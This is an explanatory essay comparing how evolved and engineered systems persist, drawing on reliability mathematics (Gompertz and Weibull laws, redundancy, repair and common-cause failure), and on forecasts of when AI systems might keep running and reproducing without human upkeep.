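# Do evolved systems outlast engineered ones, and could AI last without people?

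## What it means for a system to last

Persistence means that a system keeps working over time. The term covers three cases that are easily confused: the same parts keep working, the same individual stays alive or in service, or successors carry on after each member has gone. Living things persist largely by repairing themselves and leaving offspring, while machines depend on people to clean, mend, power and eventually replace them. This difference now matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers expect AI systems that could keep running and multiply without human labour. Others doubt it, partly because no engineered system has yet done so. Examining this dispute requires imagining that people are absent and asking only what would do the upkeep.

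A forest takes in energy and raw matter and makes its own parts from them, while a data centre, a building full of the computers on which AI models run, also needs finished parts and skilled work. When an old beech falls, seedlings grow up in the gap, fungi and insects break down the trunk, and the soil nourishes the next trees. The forest needs sunlight, rain and air from outside to do this. A data centre needs electricity from a grid, new chips, fans and drives from factories, and technicians to replace broken parts. Without these it would work for a while and then stop.

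Immanuel Kant drew nearly this contrast in his *Critique of Judgement* (1790). He described a tree as producing itself in three ways. It generates other trees of its kind, it grows by turning outside matter into its own material, and its parts keep one another going. The tree makes its leaves, for example, but the leaves also sustain the tree, and stripping them repeatedly kills it. A watch does none of this. Its wheels move one another but don't make one another, and it doesn't produce other watches or repair itself when it goes wrong.

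The philosopher of biology Nicholson (2013) gives the modern version in *Organisms ≠ Machines*. Organisms and machines both turn energy into work and have differentiated parts that operate together towards some end. But a machine serves the ends of its maker or user and needs someone outside it to notice failing parts and replace them in time, while an organism serves its own ends and does this maintenance itself.

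### The argument from longevity, and its opposite

Applied to AI, the contrast yields a short argument:

1. Evolved systems maintain themselves, and so they last.
2. Engineered systems decay unless keepers outside them do the maintenance.
3. AI is an engineered system.
4. So AI would not outlast its keepers.

An undated blog post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes what AI depends on in practice. AI runs on electricity from power plants with countless parts that can break, and people operate the plants and make the replacements. The chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, where engineers carry much of the know-how in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship. The post leaves open whether an AI could learn all this, but concludes that it could not be confident of having done so without trying it out. This is a more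 careful claim than line 4 above.

Line 4 needs more care because premise 2 can mean two things. It can mean that no engineered system has maintained itself so far, which is hard to dispute. But the conclusion requires that no engineered system could ever maintain itself, including systems that AI helps to design, and the record so far cannot show that. Defining a "machine" as something that needs an outside keeper does not help, because the dispute then moves to premise 3, which would require AI, together with robots and factories, to still be a machine in that sense.

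The biologist Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, makes a similar complaint about writers who set life apart from machinery. Levin argues that they seldom specify whether they mean the machines of the last century, today's rather different ones, or anything that engineering might ever produce. Levin also asks why engineers could not use evolution's method, trial and error with selection, and add rational design to it. This seriously weakens the claim that the longevity of evolved systems proves engineered ones could never last as long, but it does not show that anyone has built a data centre that repairs itself, or is close to doing so.

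The opposing argument is that AI and robots could replace the people who maintain machines. An AI could find faults and decide how to fix them, and robots under its direction could make the repairs. If the machine and its repairers are counted as one system, the repairs come from within it rather than from Nicholson's outside agent. An AI can also copy itself exactly, which no animal can do, and redesign its own parts instead of relying on selection to improve them.

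In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that digital models are "immortal" because exactly the same model can run on physically different machines. A network stores what it has learned in its connection strengths, or weights, which are numbers that can be copied from one machine to another. The abstract of a 2025 talk, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, adds that the model survives the total destruction of its hardware "so long as the connection strengths are stored somewhere".

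That condition is demanding because storage is itself hardware, and so is whatever machine later reads the numbers and runs them. Hinton also notes that exact copying requires high energy use and precise fabrication. Exact copying therefore frees a model from any particular chip but makes it more dependent on the industry that makes chips. Including the repairers in the system creates a similar dependence. Robots wear out too, so the larger system has to repair them and find parts for them, and it needs outside suppliers until it can make those parts itself.

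In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree mainly about how hard it would be for AI to manage without people. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, argues that human bodies are more durable than robots. Given the right inputs, a person can work for decades and a cut finger heals, whereas a prototype robot may need repair after a few days. He compares this with flight, where aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. Still, Lee declines to defend the claim that AI will never manage without people. He thinks that clever enough AI would probably find a way, possibly through a different technology that takes decades to develop. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, replies that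 present robots are held back more by their minds than by their bodies, and that AI might use something closer to biology instead of steel and plastic.

### A precedent from flight

AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) proposed a quantitative version of Lee's bird comparison. The plan was to collect problems that evolution has solved and engineers have worked on, such as flying, jumping, pumping blood and storing energy. For each problem, the researchers wanted to know how long engineers took to match evolution's best performance and then to double it, how efficient the first matching designs were, and how closely they resembled the natural ones. They hoped to find patterns that would also apply to intelligence.

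Flight was the case examined in most depth, mostly by Ronny Fernandez. When the last page was posted in December 2020, Katja Grace's *Flights of wonder* summarised the result as "Evolution mostly won." Several of the examples compared distance travelled per unit of energy. A monarch butterfly can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry, not counting what it gets from the wind. The best machine in the collection by that measure was a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel.

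AI Impacts' later entry, *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022), gives a misleadingly high figure of 1,490 metres per kilojoule for a solar-powered drone. It divides the distance of an entire flight, some 56,000 kilometres, by the energy in a single battery charge, although the sun recharged the batteries every day. It also gives the flight's length as 26 days, but the US Army statement it quotes lists that as the previous record and puts the new flight at 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. Counting one full charge for each of those 62 days reduces the figure to roughly 24 metres per kilojoule, and including the solar power that went straight to the motors would reduce it further.

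This comparison shows that we can compare evolved and engineered designs using measurements instead of intuition. The result depends on the measure, though, since an airliner beats every bird on speed and load. We can also learn little about lifetimes from energy per kilometre, and none of the aircraft had to repair itself or reproduce.

### Which lifetimes to compare

The most important choice in measuring lifetimes is the level. We can measure how long a component lasts (a cell, a chip), or an individual (a tree, a server), a lineage (a species, a product line, a program that people copy from machine to machine), or a whole ecosystem or economy. These lifetimes may differ by factors of millions, and an advantage at one level may not carry over to the next.

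*Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) contrasts living neural tissue, which uses up its own structure as it computes, with digital hardware, which engineers design to stay physically unchanged while signals pass through it. That is an idealisation, since real chips age, but over a day's work the chip is more durable than the tissue. The tissue lasts because the body keeps rebuilding it. Ororbia and Friston's *Mortal Computation* (2023) describes "mortal" computation, in which the software cannot be separated from the hardware that runs it. What such a system has learned is lost when the machine fails, whereas ordinary software can be moved to another machine.

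Individual evolved systems don't generally last longer than engineered ones. A mouse lives for two or three years, while some Roman stone bridges have stood for nearly two thousand years. The mouse lineage is far older than any bridge, but only because each generation has produced the next. At two years per generation, a lineage needs half a million generations to last a million years. The lifespan of a mouse is a separate matter from how much can go wrong in each generation before the lineage ends.

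A server's lifespan should be compared with that of a single oak, and the history of oaks with the history of servers, each generation replacing the last. Arguments that evolved systems outlast engineered ones most often go wrong by comparing one machine, which lasts a few years, with the whole oak lineage, which has existed for many millions. The oak lineage is still far older than the succession of servers, since computers have existed for less than a century, but a short history doesn't show a tendency to die out. That succession has so far always involved people.

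Hinton makes the opposite mistake by comparing a model, which looks immortal because people can copy it forever, with one person, who dies. The stored weights are a pattern that passes from one piece of hardware to the next, so their nearest living counterpart is a genome, which also outlives every body that carries it. The comparison should be between exact copying that depends on factories and inexact copying that organisms carry out themselves.

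The levels are not always easy to tell apart. Nicholson points out that biologists struggle to decide whether an insect colony is one organism or a population of them. A data centre is hard to classify for the same reason, since it counts as an individual if we ask when the whole building shuts down, but as a population if we ask how many of its servers still run.

### Four grades of persistence

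We also have to specify, besides the level, how much of its own upkeep a system does. The least demanding grade is running on stocks, where the system keeps working by using up existing equipment, fuel and spares without making new ones. A space probe does this, as does a data centre on backup generators.

A self-maintaining system can find and repair its own faults, given a supply of parts and energy. The next grade is a self-reproducing system, which makes working copies of itself, though it may still rely on something else for the materials. A mule with enough fodder is self-maintaining because its wounds and broken bones heal, but it falls short of self-reproducing because it is almost always sterile.

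A grade has to be given for a particular level, or the word "copy" misleads. A computer worm reproduces very well as software, but it makes no computers, so at the level of hardware it is running on stocks. An AI that copied its weights onto every machine it could reach would likewise have more copies but a fixed supply of chips to run them on.

The most demanding grade is full self-sufficiency, in which the system also provides the parts, materials and energy it needs to maintain and copy itself, so that it could continue indefinitely. (Engineers call the share of these that a system can produce itself "closure".) Hardly any single organism is fully self-sufficient. A rabbit needs grass, and the grass needs soil that other organisms have made. An ecosystem can be fully self-sufficient if it has sunlight from outside, so it should be compared with an entire industrial economy rather than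 a robot or a model.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a January post from the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) defines the term as a set of AI systems together with the physical infrastructure that would let them keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if there were no people. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that produces and powers them, and robots to build and maintain that industry. Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace the power stations and buildings. They might multiply for a time by making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. After that they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power sources. Cotra requires growth up to physical limits, which is stricter than holding steady, and accepts that AI systems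 in early 2026 fell well short of this definition.

Capability alone does not satisfy this definition. Suppose AI could run every step of chip-making and power generation, but people still built and maintained the power plants. If those people disappeared, the AI might know what to do but lack the robots to do it before the grid failed. An earlier definition from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is much closer to a test of ability, because it assumes the AI has a robot body. According to Coinlive, Buterin would count an AI as generally intelligent if, uploaded into a robot body after people had vanished, it could continue civilisation by itself.

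Cotra considers it a merit of the definition that it depends on deployment. Cotra argues that once AI can handle every part of its own production, the firms involved will race to let it, because that is faster and cheaper, and that a forecast should bring out any real disagreement about this. Lee does disagree, and expects that for a good while at least, firms will find it cheaper to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest.

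That remainder could keep an AI economy short of self-sufficiency for years after the great majority of it was automated, so Cotra also proposes weaker milestones. One, from a later post in Planned Obsolescence, is "adequacy", the point at which machines can just barely produce something in a sector without people. In the conversation with Lee, Cotra suggests counting how many people a given population of AIs still needs and tracking the number as it falls. Nobody has made that count, but Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people.

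## How systems wear out when nothing is repaired

How urgently AI would need people depends partly on how fast its equipment would fail once people stopped replacing parts. Engineers study this kind of failure in reliability theory, and demographers use the same mathematics for human deaths, so animals and machines can be compared in the same terms. The simplest case is a system that nobody repairs and that can't repair itself.

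Two functions describe how such systems fail. The survival function, S(x), is the probability that a system still works at age x. Suppose a factory installs 1,000 identical pumps on the same day and 800 of them still run after five years, so S(5) is about 0.8. The hazard rate, h(x), is the chance per unit of time that a system still working at age x will fail. If 40 of those 800 pumps fail during the sixth year, the hazard rate at that age is about 40/800, or 0.05 a year. The calculation leaves out the 200 pumps that had already failed, because they can't fail again.

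The hazard rate is h(x) = −S′(x)/S(x), the speed at which the survival function S falls divided by its current value. Either function determines the other, and the area under the survival curve is the mean time to failure. A system ages if its hazard rate rises with age. Eskin and Vural point out in *Demographics of co-ageing complex systems* (2024) that jet engines age by this definition and radioactive nuclei don't.

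### Three laws of failure

If the hazard rate is a constant, k, then S(x) = e⁻ᵏˣ, and failures follow the exponential law. A part with k = 0.1 a year lasts 10 years on average, and one that has already run for 20 years is no more likely to fail in the next year than a new one. A system that doesn't age can still have a short life if k is high. Radioactive atoms follow this law. According to Gavrilov and Gavrilova, in *The Quest for the General Theory of Aging and Longevity*, so do many wild animal populations in which outside causes kill most members early.

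Under the Weibull law, the hazard grows as a power of age, h(x) = a·xᵐ. With m = 2, the hazard quadruples whenever age doubles, as it does between years 1 and 2, but rises by only 21 per cent between years 10 and 11.

Under the Gompertz law, h(x) = R·eᵇˣ, the hazard grows by the same factor every year. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz found this pattern in English life tables in 1825. *Deciphering death* (Kirkwood, 2015) describes how the biophysicist George Sacher later compared species by the time their death rate takes to double. He calculated a doubling time of 220 days for house mice and 3,100 days, or about eight and a half years, for white American women in 1969.

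R sets the level of the hazard and b sets how fast it rises with age, and one can change without the other. Kirkwood gives the example of Australian prisoners of war in Japanese camps in 1945, who died at much higher rates than Australian civilians. In both groups the rate rose with age in the same proportion, so the camps had raised R without changing b. To account for deaths unrelated to age, such as accidents, actuaries often add a constant to the formula and call the result the Gompertz–Makeham law.

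Gavrilov and Gavrilova report that organisms more often follow the Gompertz law and technical devices the Weibull law. *Statistical analysis of the remaining human life expectancy* (2026) reports that the Gompertz–Makeham curve fits human mortality between ages 30 and 80 significantly better than the Weibull curve does. However, some organisms follow the Weibull law, and the freshwater polyp *Hydra* shows no apparent ageing. Nielsen, Jensen and colleagues (2024) mention in *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components* that failures of computer code have followed the Gompertz law. The two curves can also be hard to tell apart. In *Biological implications of the Weibull and Gompertz models of aging*, both described simulated ages at death reasonably well.

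Real machines may follow none of the three laws from beginning to end. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, analysed 504,624 hard drives belonging to the storage company Backblaze. Over 2.0 million drive-years, 31,881 drives either failed or looked so likely to fail that the company removed them, about 1.6 per hundred drives a year. The hazard fell at first and rose again at older ages, a shape engineers call a bathtub curve. The usual explanation is that drives with hidden flaws fail early and the rest run fairly safely until they wear out, though the records don't identify the physical causes. Human death rates follow a similar pattern, dropping after infancy and then climbing with age.

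### How parts that don't age make a system that does

Gavrilov and Gavrilova use redundancy to explain how a system could age even if none of its parts did. They argue that explaining a system's ageing by the ageing of its parts only moves the problem from organs to cells and eventually to atoms, which don't age.

Suppose a system has n identical parts, any one of which can keep it going. The parts fail independently, each with a constant hazard k, and nobody replaces them.

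1. The chance that a given part has failed by age x is 1 − e⁻ᵏˣ.
2. The system fails only when all n parts have failed, and the chance of that by age x is (1 − e⁻ᵏˣ)ⁿ.
3. The survival function is therefore S(x) = 1 − (1 − e⁻ᵏˣ)ⁿ.
4. The definition of the hazard rate then gives h(x) = n k e⁻ᵏˣ (1 − e⁻ᵏˣ)ⁿ⁻¹ / [1 − (1 − e⁻ᵏˣ)ⁿ].

While x is much smaller than 1/k, 1 − e⁻ᵏˣ is close to kx, so the hazard is close to n kⁿ xⁿ⁻¹. This is a Weibull law, with the hazard proportional to age raised to the power n − 1. At great ages the hazard levels off at k, the hazard of a single part.

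The reason is that the system can fail only when it is down to its last part. Its hazard at any age equals k times the chance that a working system of that age has exactly one part left. That chance is almost zero when the system is new and approaches one as it ages.

With three parts and k = 0.1 a year, the formula gives these values:

| Age in years | Chance that a single part still works | Chance that the three-part system still works | Hazard of the three-part system, per year |
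|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 99.9% | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 60.7% | 93.9% | 0.030 |
| 10 | 36.8% | 74.7% | 0.059 |
| 20 | 13.5% | 35.4% | 0.086 |
| 30 | 5.0% | 14.2% | 0.095 |

A single part has a constant hazard of 0.1, so it doesn't age. The three-part system ages quickly, with a hazard that starts at a fortieth of that and rises almost fortyfold in 30 years, but at every age it is still less likely to fail than the single part. A steep rise in the hazard is therefore not a reliable sign of a short life. In this model, the hazard rises most steeply in the systems with the most parts, which also last longest.

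The mean life of the three-part system is 18.3 years, against 10 for one part. With three parts at risk, the first failure comes after 3.3 years on average, the second after another 5, and the last after another 10. A fourth part would add only 2.5 years and a fifth only 2, and a mean life of 100 years would take more than 12,000 parts. Extra parts help so little because they all start wearing out at once. A spare kept intact in its box would add a full 10 years, if someone were there to fit it. The example leaves out common-cause failure, such as a flood that destroys all three parts at once.

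Differences in redundancy also show up mainly in early life. With five parts, the hazard at year 1 is about 0.00004, about 66 times lower than with three. By year 30 it is 0.090, barely lower than the 0.095 for three parts. Gavrilov and Gavrilova cite a fruit fly experiment that agrees with this, in which groups that differed markedly in robustness when young had the same death rates late in life.

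### Why organisms and machines might follow different laws

This derivation produces a Weibull law, so it fits machines better than organisms. Gavrilov and Gavrilova get the Gompertz law by also assuming that organisms begin life full of defects.

In their fuller model, an organism consists of many essential blocks, each with a stock of interchangeable elements, and it dies as soon as any block loses its last working element. Because many elements are faulty from the start, some blocks begin with more working elements than others. Suppose these numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent chance events, with an average of c. A block that starts with n working elements has an early hazard of n kⁿ xⁿ⁻¹. Averaging this over the Poisson distribution gives

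c k e⁻ᶜ × [1 + ckx + (ckx)²/2! + (ckx)³/3! + …].

The series in brackets is the expansion of eᶜᵏˣ, so the hazard rises exponentially with age, which is the Gompertz law with b = ck. Early in life, most of the hazard comes from the few blocks that started with one or two working elements. Blocks that started with more become dangerous later, and their hazards rise as higher powers of age, so the hazards of all the blocks add up to an exponential.

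Gavrilov and Gavrilova trace the defects to how bodies form. A factory can test components before assembling them, but their size and cost limit how many it can use. A body assembles itself from untested cells, which are so small that it can have enormous numbers of them. On this account, machines are reliable because their parts are good, and organisms because they have so many. What matters is how many parts can stand in for one another, so a modern processor is not a counterexample just because it has billions of transistors.

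Gavrilov and Gavrilova's main example of early loss is human egg cells. A female fetus has 6 to 7 million eggs at four to five months, 1 to 2 million at birth and only 0.3 to 0.5 million at puberty. This shows that a body can lose most of its stock of a cell type very early. It is weaker evidence about death, because women don't die when their eggs run out. Gavrilov and Gavrilova also mention that apparently normal young tissue carries many mutations. This is closer to the evidence needed to support the theory, but it doesn't show that the number of working elements follows a Poisson distribution.

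If the theory is right, small improvements at the start of life should have large effects. Raising the average number of working elements per block from 10 to 11 would cut the initial hazard by about 60 per cent, although the hazard would then rise 10 per cent faster. The theory also implies that the difference between organisms and machines lies in how they are built, and that a sufficiently faulty machine should behave more like an organism. In an anecdote that fits this prediction, Gavrilov and Gavrilova recall working with dilapidated computers in Russia in the 1980s whose behaviour they could describe only in human terms, such as character and changes of mood.

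### Failures that spread

In the block model, one element's failure doesn't affect the others. Real systems are rarely like this. A failing heart damages the kidneys, and a failed cooling fan lets the electronics around it overheat.

Vural, Morrison and Mahadevan (2013), in *Increased Network Interdependency Leads to Aging*, raise three objections to the block model. The model doesn't reproduce the high death rate of infancy and the drop that follows. To match the late-life death rate of a nematode worm with about ten organs, it would need roughly a tenth of the worm's cells to die every day, far more than experiments find. The shape of its death-rate curve also depends heavily on how many redundant cells each organ has, and the theory assumes a particular distribution of those numbers without independent evidence.

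One model of ageing uses a network of components that depend on one another. The network grows one component at a time, so that each new component relies on an existing one and another existing one relies on it. Once the network is built, every working component has a small chance of breaking at each step, and a component also stops working if most of those it relies on have stopped. The full model also allows repair. Without repair, the network decays slowly at first, though it loses components nearly twice as fast as it would if they were independent. When the working share falls to between 50 and 60 per cent, almost all the remaining components fail at once.

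Without repair, the simulated networks last on average only about a fifth as long as an isolated component would. Three interchangeable parts, by contrast, lasted almost twice as long as one. Adding parts prolongs a system's life if they can replace one another, but can shorten it if they need one another. A data centre has thousands of similar servers that can replace one another, but they all rely on the same power and cooling.

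Nielsen and colleagues reach the Gompertz law with less machinery. They assume N subsystems, of which F have failed, and let each working subsystem fail at a rate proportional to F. The average number of failures then follows

dF/dt = rF(N − F).

While F is small, N − F is almost constant, so the number of failures grows exponentially, as eʳᴺᵗ. The growth slows as fewer working subsystems remain. Nielsen and colleagues also assume that the risk of death is proportional to F/N and that death usually comes while this fraction is still small. The death rate then rises exponentially too, and it may level off at very old ages. If each subsystem failed independently at a constant rate, the model would not produce the Gompertz law.

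The risk of death would still rise exponentially if it were not simply proportional to the number of failures, F. If death required several particular failures together, the risk would rise as a power of F, and a power of an exponential is still an exponential. The exponential rise comes almost entirely from the assumption that failures cause more failures. The model also needs far fewer initial defects than Gavrilov and Gavrilova's. To match Danish deaths between 1990 and 2019, Nielsen and colleagues used a million subsystems, with only ten of them broken at the start.

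A system's surroundings can also change its hazard curve. Eskin and Vural simulate two networks that damage each other, each doing damage in proportion to how much of it still works. One network's hazard rises until about when the other usually dies, then dips and later rises again. They find similar bumps in the death rates of worms with a bacterial infection and of trees competing for light, and in the rate at which online chess games end. After they changed only the setting for how much damage the bacteria do, their model also matched the death rates of worms treated with antibiotics. A hazard curve measured in one environment may therefore not hold for the same system in another.

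### Levelling off in flies, people and cars

If ageing were unique to living things, machines should not reproduce its finer details. One such detail is that death rates stop accelerating at very old ages, and sometimes stop rising. Gompertz noticed that the yearly death rate in his life tables stayed at about a quarter from age 92 onwards. In *Biodemographic Trajectories of Longevity*, Vaupel, Carey and colleagues found a slowdown in every species for which they had large enough numbers. Human death rates rise more slowly after age 80, and the death rate in a group of 1.2 million Mediterranean fruit flies eventually fell.

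Manufactured goods show the same pattern. According to Gavrilov and Gavrilova, A. C. Economos reported in 1979 that the failure rates of steel samples, industrial relays and motor heat insulation stopped rising towards the end of their lives. Vaupel and colleagues found that the death rate of cars rose more slowly as the cars aged. They used American registration records for Chevrolets and Toyotas from the 1970 and 1980 model years, and counted a car as dead once its owner no longer registered it.

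The cars are weaker evidence than the steel samples and relays, because their curve reflects owners' decisions as well as wear. Owners repair their cars, and they may scrap one that still runs because it isn't worth the insurance, or keep an old one because they are fond of it.

The redundancy model offers one explanation of the levelling-off, since a system that is down to its last part has no redundancy left to lose. Vaupel and colleagues discuss another, which is that the frailest members of a population die first. Suppose half of a group of machines have a constant hazard of 0.3 a year and the other half 0.05. The hazard for the whole group starts at 0.175 and falls to about 0.07 after ten years, although no machine has become safer, because most of the high-hazard machines have failed.

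Experiments haven't settled which explanation is right. Kirkwood describes a study of genetically identical fruit flies that were made as alike as possible. The rise in death rates still slowed in 101 of 106 populations, including the controls, which suggests that differences from early development aren't the main cause. But experiments on nematode worms support the frailty explanation. Under either explanation, few very old people would live much longer. If a quarter died each year, as Gompertz's rate implies, about 6 per cent of people aged 92 would live another ten years.

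### What the curves leave open

A good fit to a mortality curve doesn't show that a model's mechanism is the real one. In *A Tale of Two Pathways to Gompertz Mortality*, Li, Zhou and Zhu (2026) compared Nielsen and colleagues' model, in which failures accumulate and cause more failures, with a "vitality" model, in which each person starts with a reserve that runs down and the person dies when it reaches zero. They fitted both to the death rates of Canadian women aged 30 to 110 in 2019. Both models had the same relative squared error, 0.7559, compared with 1.2827 for the plain Gompertz law.

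The two models tie because, in the versions that Li and colleagues fitted, both hazards can be rewritten as A·eᵇˣ/(1 + D·eᵇˣ), with A, b and D free to vary. They give the same family of curves but explain it differently, so no amount of data on death rates could decide between them. Li and colleagues also found that changing how much people differ in their starting reserve alters the vitality curve considerably, while changing how much they differ in initial failures hardly affects the other model's curve. Anyone who could measure these starting conditions could therefore test the models against each other.

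Vural and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their own model. They searched for other settings that gave much the same mortality curve as a network of 250 components without repair, and found 214, with up to 2,000 components and repair rates up to nine times the rate of damage. So we can't reliably tell from a mortality curve whether a system repairs itself, and self-repair is supposed to be what separates organisms from machines.

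It is hard to predict how long machines will last beyond the ages anyone has observed. Only 2 per cent of the operating time in Amer and Long's records comes from hard drives more than eight years old. Models that gave similar forecasts for three years ahead differed by up to 18 percentage points on the share of drives that would survive fifteen years. Forecasts of how long abandoned computers would keep running have the same problem, and AI chips have a much shorter record than hard drives.

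The uncertainty about mechanisms matters less for comparing evolved and engineered systems, because every mechanism described here could operate in either kind, and both kinds age. If evolved systems last longer, the reason must be something other than freedom from wear, such as how fast their parts fail or whether new parts replace them. Gavrilov and Gavrilova's result applies only to irreplaceable elements. Skin constantly replaces its cells, while a pump keeps the same bearings until someone changes them.

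## How much repair extends a system's life

If something replaces each part soon after it fails, a system can last far longer than any of its parts. This takes four steps: detecting a fault, finding the part responsible, replacing that part or working around it, and checking that the system works again. NASA's engineers went through all four when the space probe Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data in November 2023, after 46 years in flight. They noticed the fault immediately, but took until the following spring to trace it to a chip that held about 3 per cent of one computer's memory. They couldn't replace the chip, so they moved its code elsewhere in the memory. Two days later the probe's reply reached Earth and confirmed that the repair had worked.

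Identifying which part has failed shows how urgent the repair is. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, give the example of a system that works as long as either part 3 works or parts 1 and 2 both do. If the parts fail independently at the same constant rate, losing part 1 leaves 86 per cent of the original expected life, and losing part 3 leaves 43 per cent. On 22 test networks, the best repair rule based on expected remaining life cost a median of only 4.2 per cent less than the best rule of repairing after a fixed number of failures.

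### A repaired pair

Li (2016), in *Reliability Calculation of a Parallel Redundant System*, derives how long a pair of parts lasts when repairs are possible. Suppose a machine has two cooling fans, either of which can cool it alone. Each working fan fails at a constant rate λ, and a repair takes 1/μ on average, where μ is the repair rate. The machine overheats only if the second fan fails while the first is still broken.

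A shorter derivation than Li's uses T₂, the mean time to failure with both fans working, and T₁, the mean time with only one.

1. With both fans working, the first failure comes after 1/(2λ) on average and leaves one fan. So T₂ = 1/(2λ) + T₁.
2. With one fan working, the next event comes after 1/(λ + μ) on average. It is a completed repair with probability μ/(λ + μ), and otherwise the machine fails. So T₁ = 1/(λ + μ) + T₂·μ/(λ + μ).
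3. Substituting the second equation into the first gives T₂ = (3λ + μ)/(2λ²).

If λ is 0.1 a year, a single fan lasts ten years on average. Without repair, μ is zero and the pair lasts 15 years. If repairs take a week, μ is 52 a year and the pair lasts about 2,600 years. One of the fans fails roughly every five years, but the chance that the other fails before the repair is finished is about 1 in 520. Without repair, adding any realistic number of fans would not make the system last as long.

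### Why real pairs don't last 2,600 years

That figure assumes that every fault is detected immediately. Li calls the share of failures that a system can detect and isolate its "coverage". When the system detects a fan's failure, the other fan takes over, but an undetected failure of either fan brings the whole system down. With 95 per cent coverage and one-week repairs, the pair would last about 97 years. Delays in finding faults also shorten the pair's life. If technicians inspect the fans only once a year, the pair's mean life is about 110 years, even if they replace a dead fan as soon as they find it.

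The formula also assumes that the fans fail independently. A common-cause failure, such as a power surge or a design flaw, disables both. In their teaching slides *Markov Methods*, Lundteigen and Rausand represent this by adding a direct path from "all working" to "all failed", leaving no time for repair. The table compares independent failures with a case in which 5 per cent of each fan's failures also disable the other.

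| Average repair time | Mean life of the pair, independent failures | Mean life of the pair, 5% shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 15 years | 15 years |
| One year | 65 years | 53 years |
| One month | 615 years | 155 years |
| One week | 2,615 years | 187 years |
| One day | 18,265 years | 198 years |

Shared failures happen once in 200 years on average, so repair, however fast, cannot raise the system's mean life above 200 years. Without repair, shared failures hardly matter because the fans wear out first. As repair improves, shared causes account for more of the remaining risk.

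Five per cent is realistic. Engineers commonly assume 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed redundant equipment. In *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, Ma and Kvarfordt (2021) estimate from American nuclear power plant records that the figure is about 2 per cent for a typical pair, down from 4 per cent in older data. At 2 per cent, our fans would last about 420 years on average. But the estimate for the screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water is 15 per cent in extreme conditions, and at that level the fans would last only about 65 years on average.

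The number of common-cause events at these plants fell from more than 30 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. Ma and Kvarfordt list better maintenance as the leading defence, along with closer monitoring and more diverse equipment. Human error is also among the main causes, and one technician can easily make the same mistake on both units. The rate of common-cause events therefore depends on the quality of upkeep, and a low rate achieved by skilled staff may not continue without them.

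Identical software is an especially clear example of a shared cause of failure. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a counter in the Boeing 787's generator controllers would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. If an aircraft's four main controllers had all started at the same time, they would all have shut down at the same time. Similarly, a flaw that disables one copy of an AI model may disable every identical copy that meets the same conditions.

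Finally, the formula holds only if the supply of new fans never runs out. The pair uses up one about every five years, so 20 spares last roughly a century. The last two fans then survive another 15 years, which brings the system's mean life to about 113 years after allowing for the small chance of an earlier double failure. If 5 per cent of failures are also shared, the mean falls to about 88 years. If all 22 fans ran from the start, it would be only 37 years.

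If failures are independent and the stock of spares is fixed, faster repairs barely help, but 40 spares would raise the system's mean life to about 207 years. This assumes that spares don't deteriorate in storage, which is optimistic for anything with lubricants or rubber seals. To last longer, the system would have to make new fans or get them elsewhere.

### Checking with parts that make mistakes

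The mechanism that detects faults in a system can itself be wrong, and so can a second mechanism added to check the first. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in 1956, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, that this problem can be solved if errors are independent and rare enough.

Von Neumann's simplest scheme uses majority voting. Three copies of a signal enter a component that outputs whatever at least two of them agree on. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, and the voting component itself makes an error with probability ε. The output is then wrong with probability

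ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³),

where 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. The outputs of three such voters become the inputs of the next, and so on through many layers.

If ε is 1 per cent, the error rate settles at about 1.03 per cent, however many layers there are. Without voting, a chain of single components with the same ε would give the wrong signal 43 per cent of the time after 100 steps. At an ε of 10 per cent, voting still holds the error rate to about 15 per cent. But if ε exceeds one sixth, known as the error threshold, the voters add errors faster than they remove them, and the error rate approaches 50 per cent as layers are added.

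Tripling the copies at every layer soon requires an impossible number of components, so von Neumann also designed a scheme that needs fewer. In it, a bundle of wires carries each signal, and the machine repeatedly compares wires chosen at random. The scheme tolerated component error rates of up to about 1 per cent. He calculated that at a rate of half a per cent, a bundle of 1,000 wires would malfunction about 3 per cent of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 about twice in ten billion operations.

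So a reliable system doesn't need a perfect inspector. But the proof is about momentary errors. If components fail permanently, the number of working wires falls until too few are left, so someone still has to replace the failed components. Voting also fails when most of the copies make the same mistake.

### How bodies repair themselves

Cells repair DNA much as a technician would maintain our pair of fans. Each strand of DNA determines the other, so a cell can repair damage on one strand by reading the opposite one. A human cell does this tens of thousands of times a day. In one common kind of repair, an enzyme finds a damaged base, one of the "letters" of DNA, and removes it. Other enzymes cut the strand, insert the base that matches the opposite strand, and seal the gap. Radiation can break both strands at the same place, which is a common-cause failure. The cell can sometimes restore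 the missing sequence from another copy of the chromosome, but otherwise it rejoins the ends and may lose some letters.

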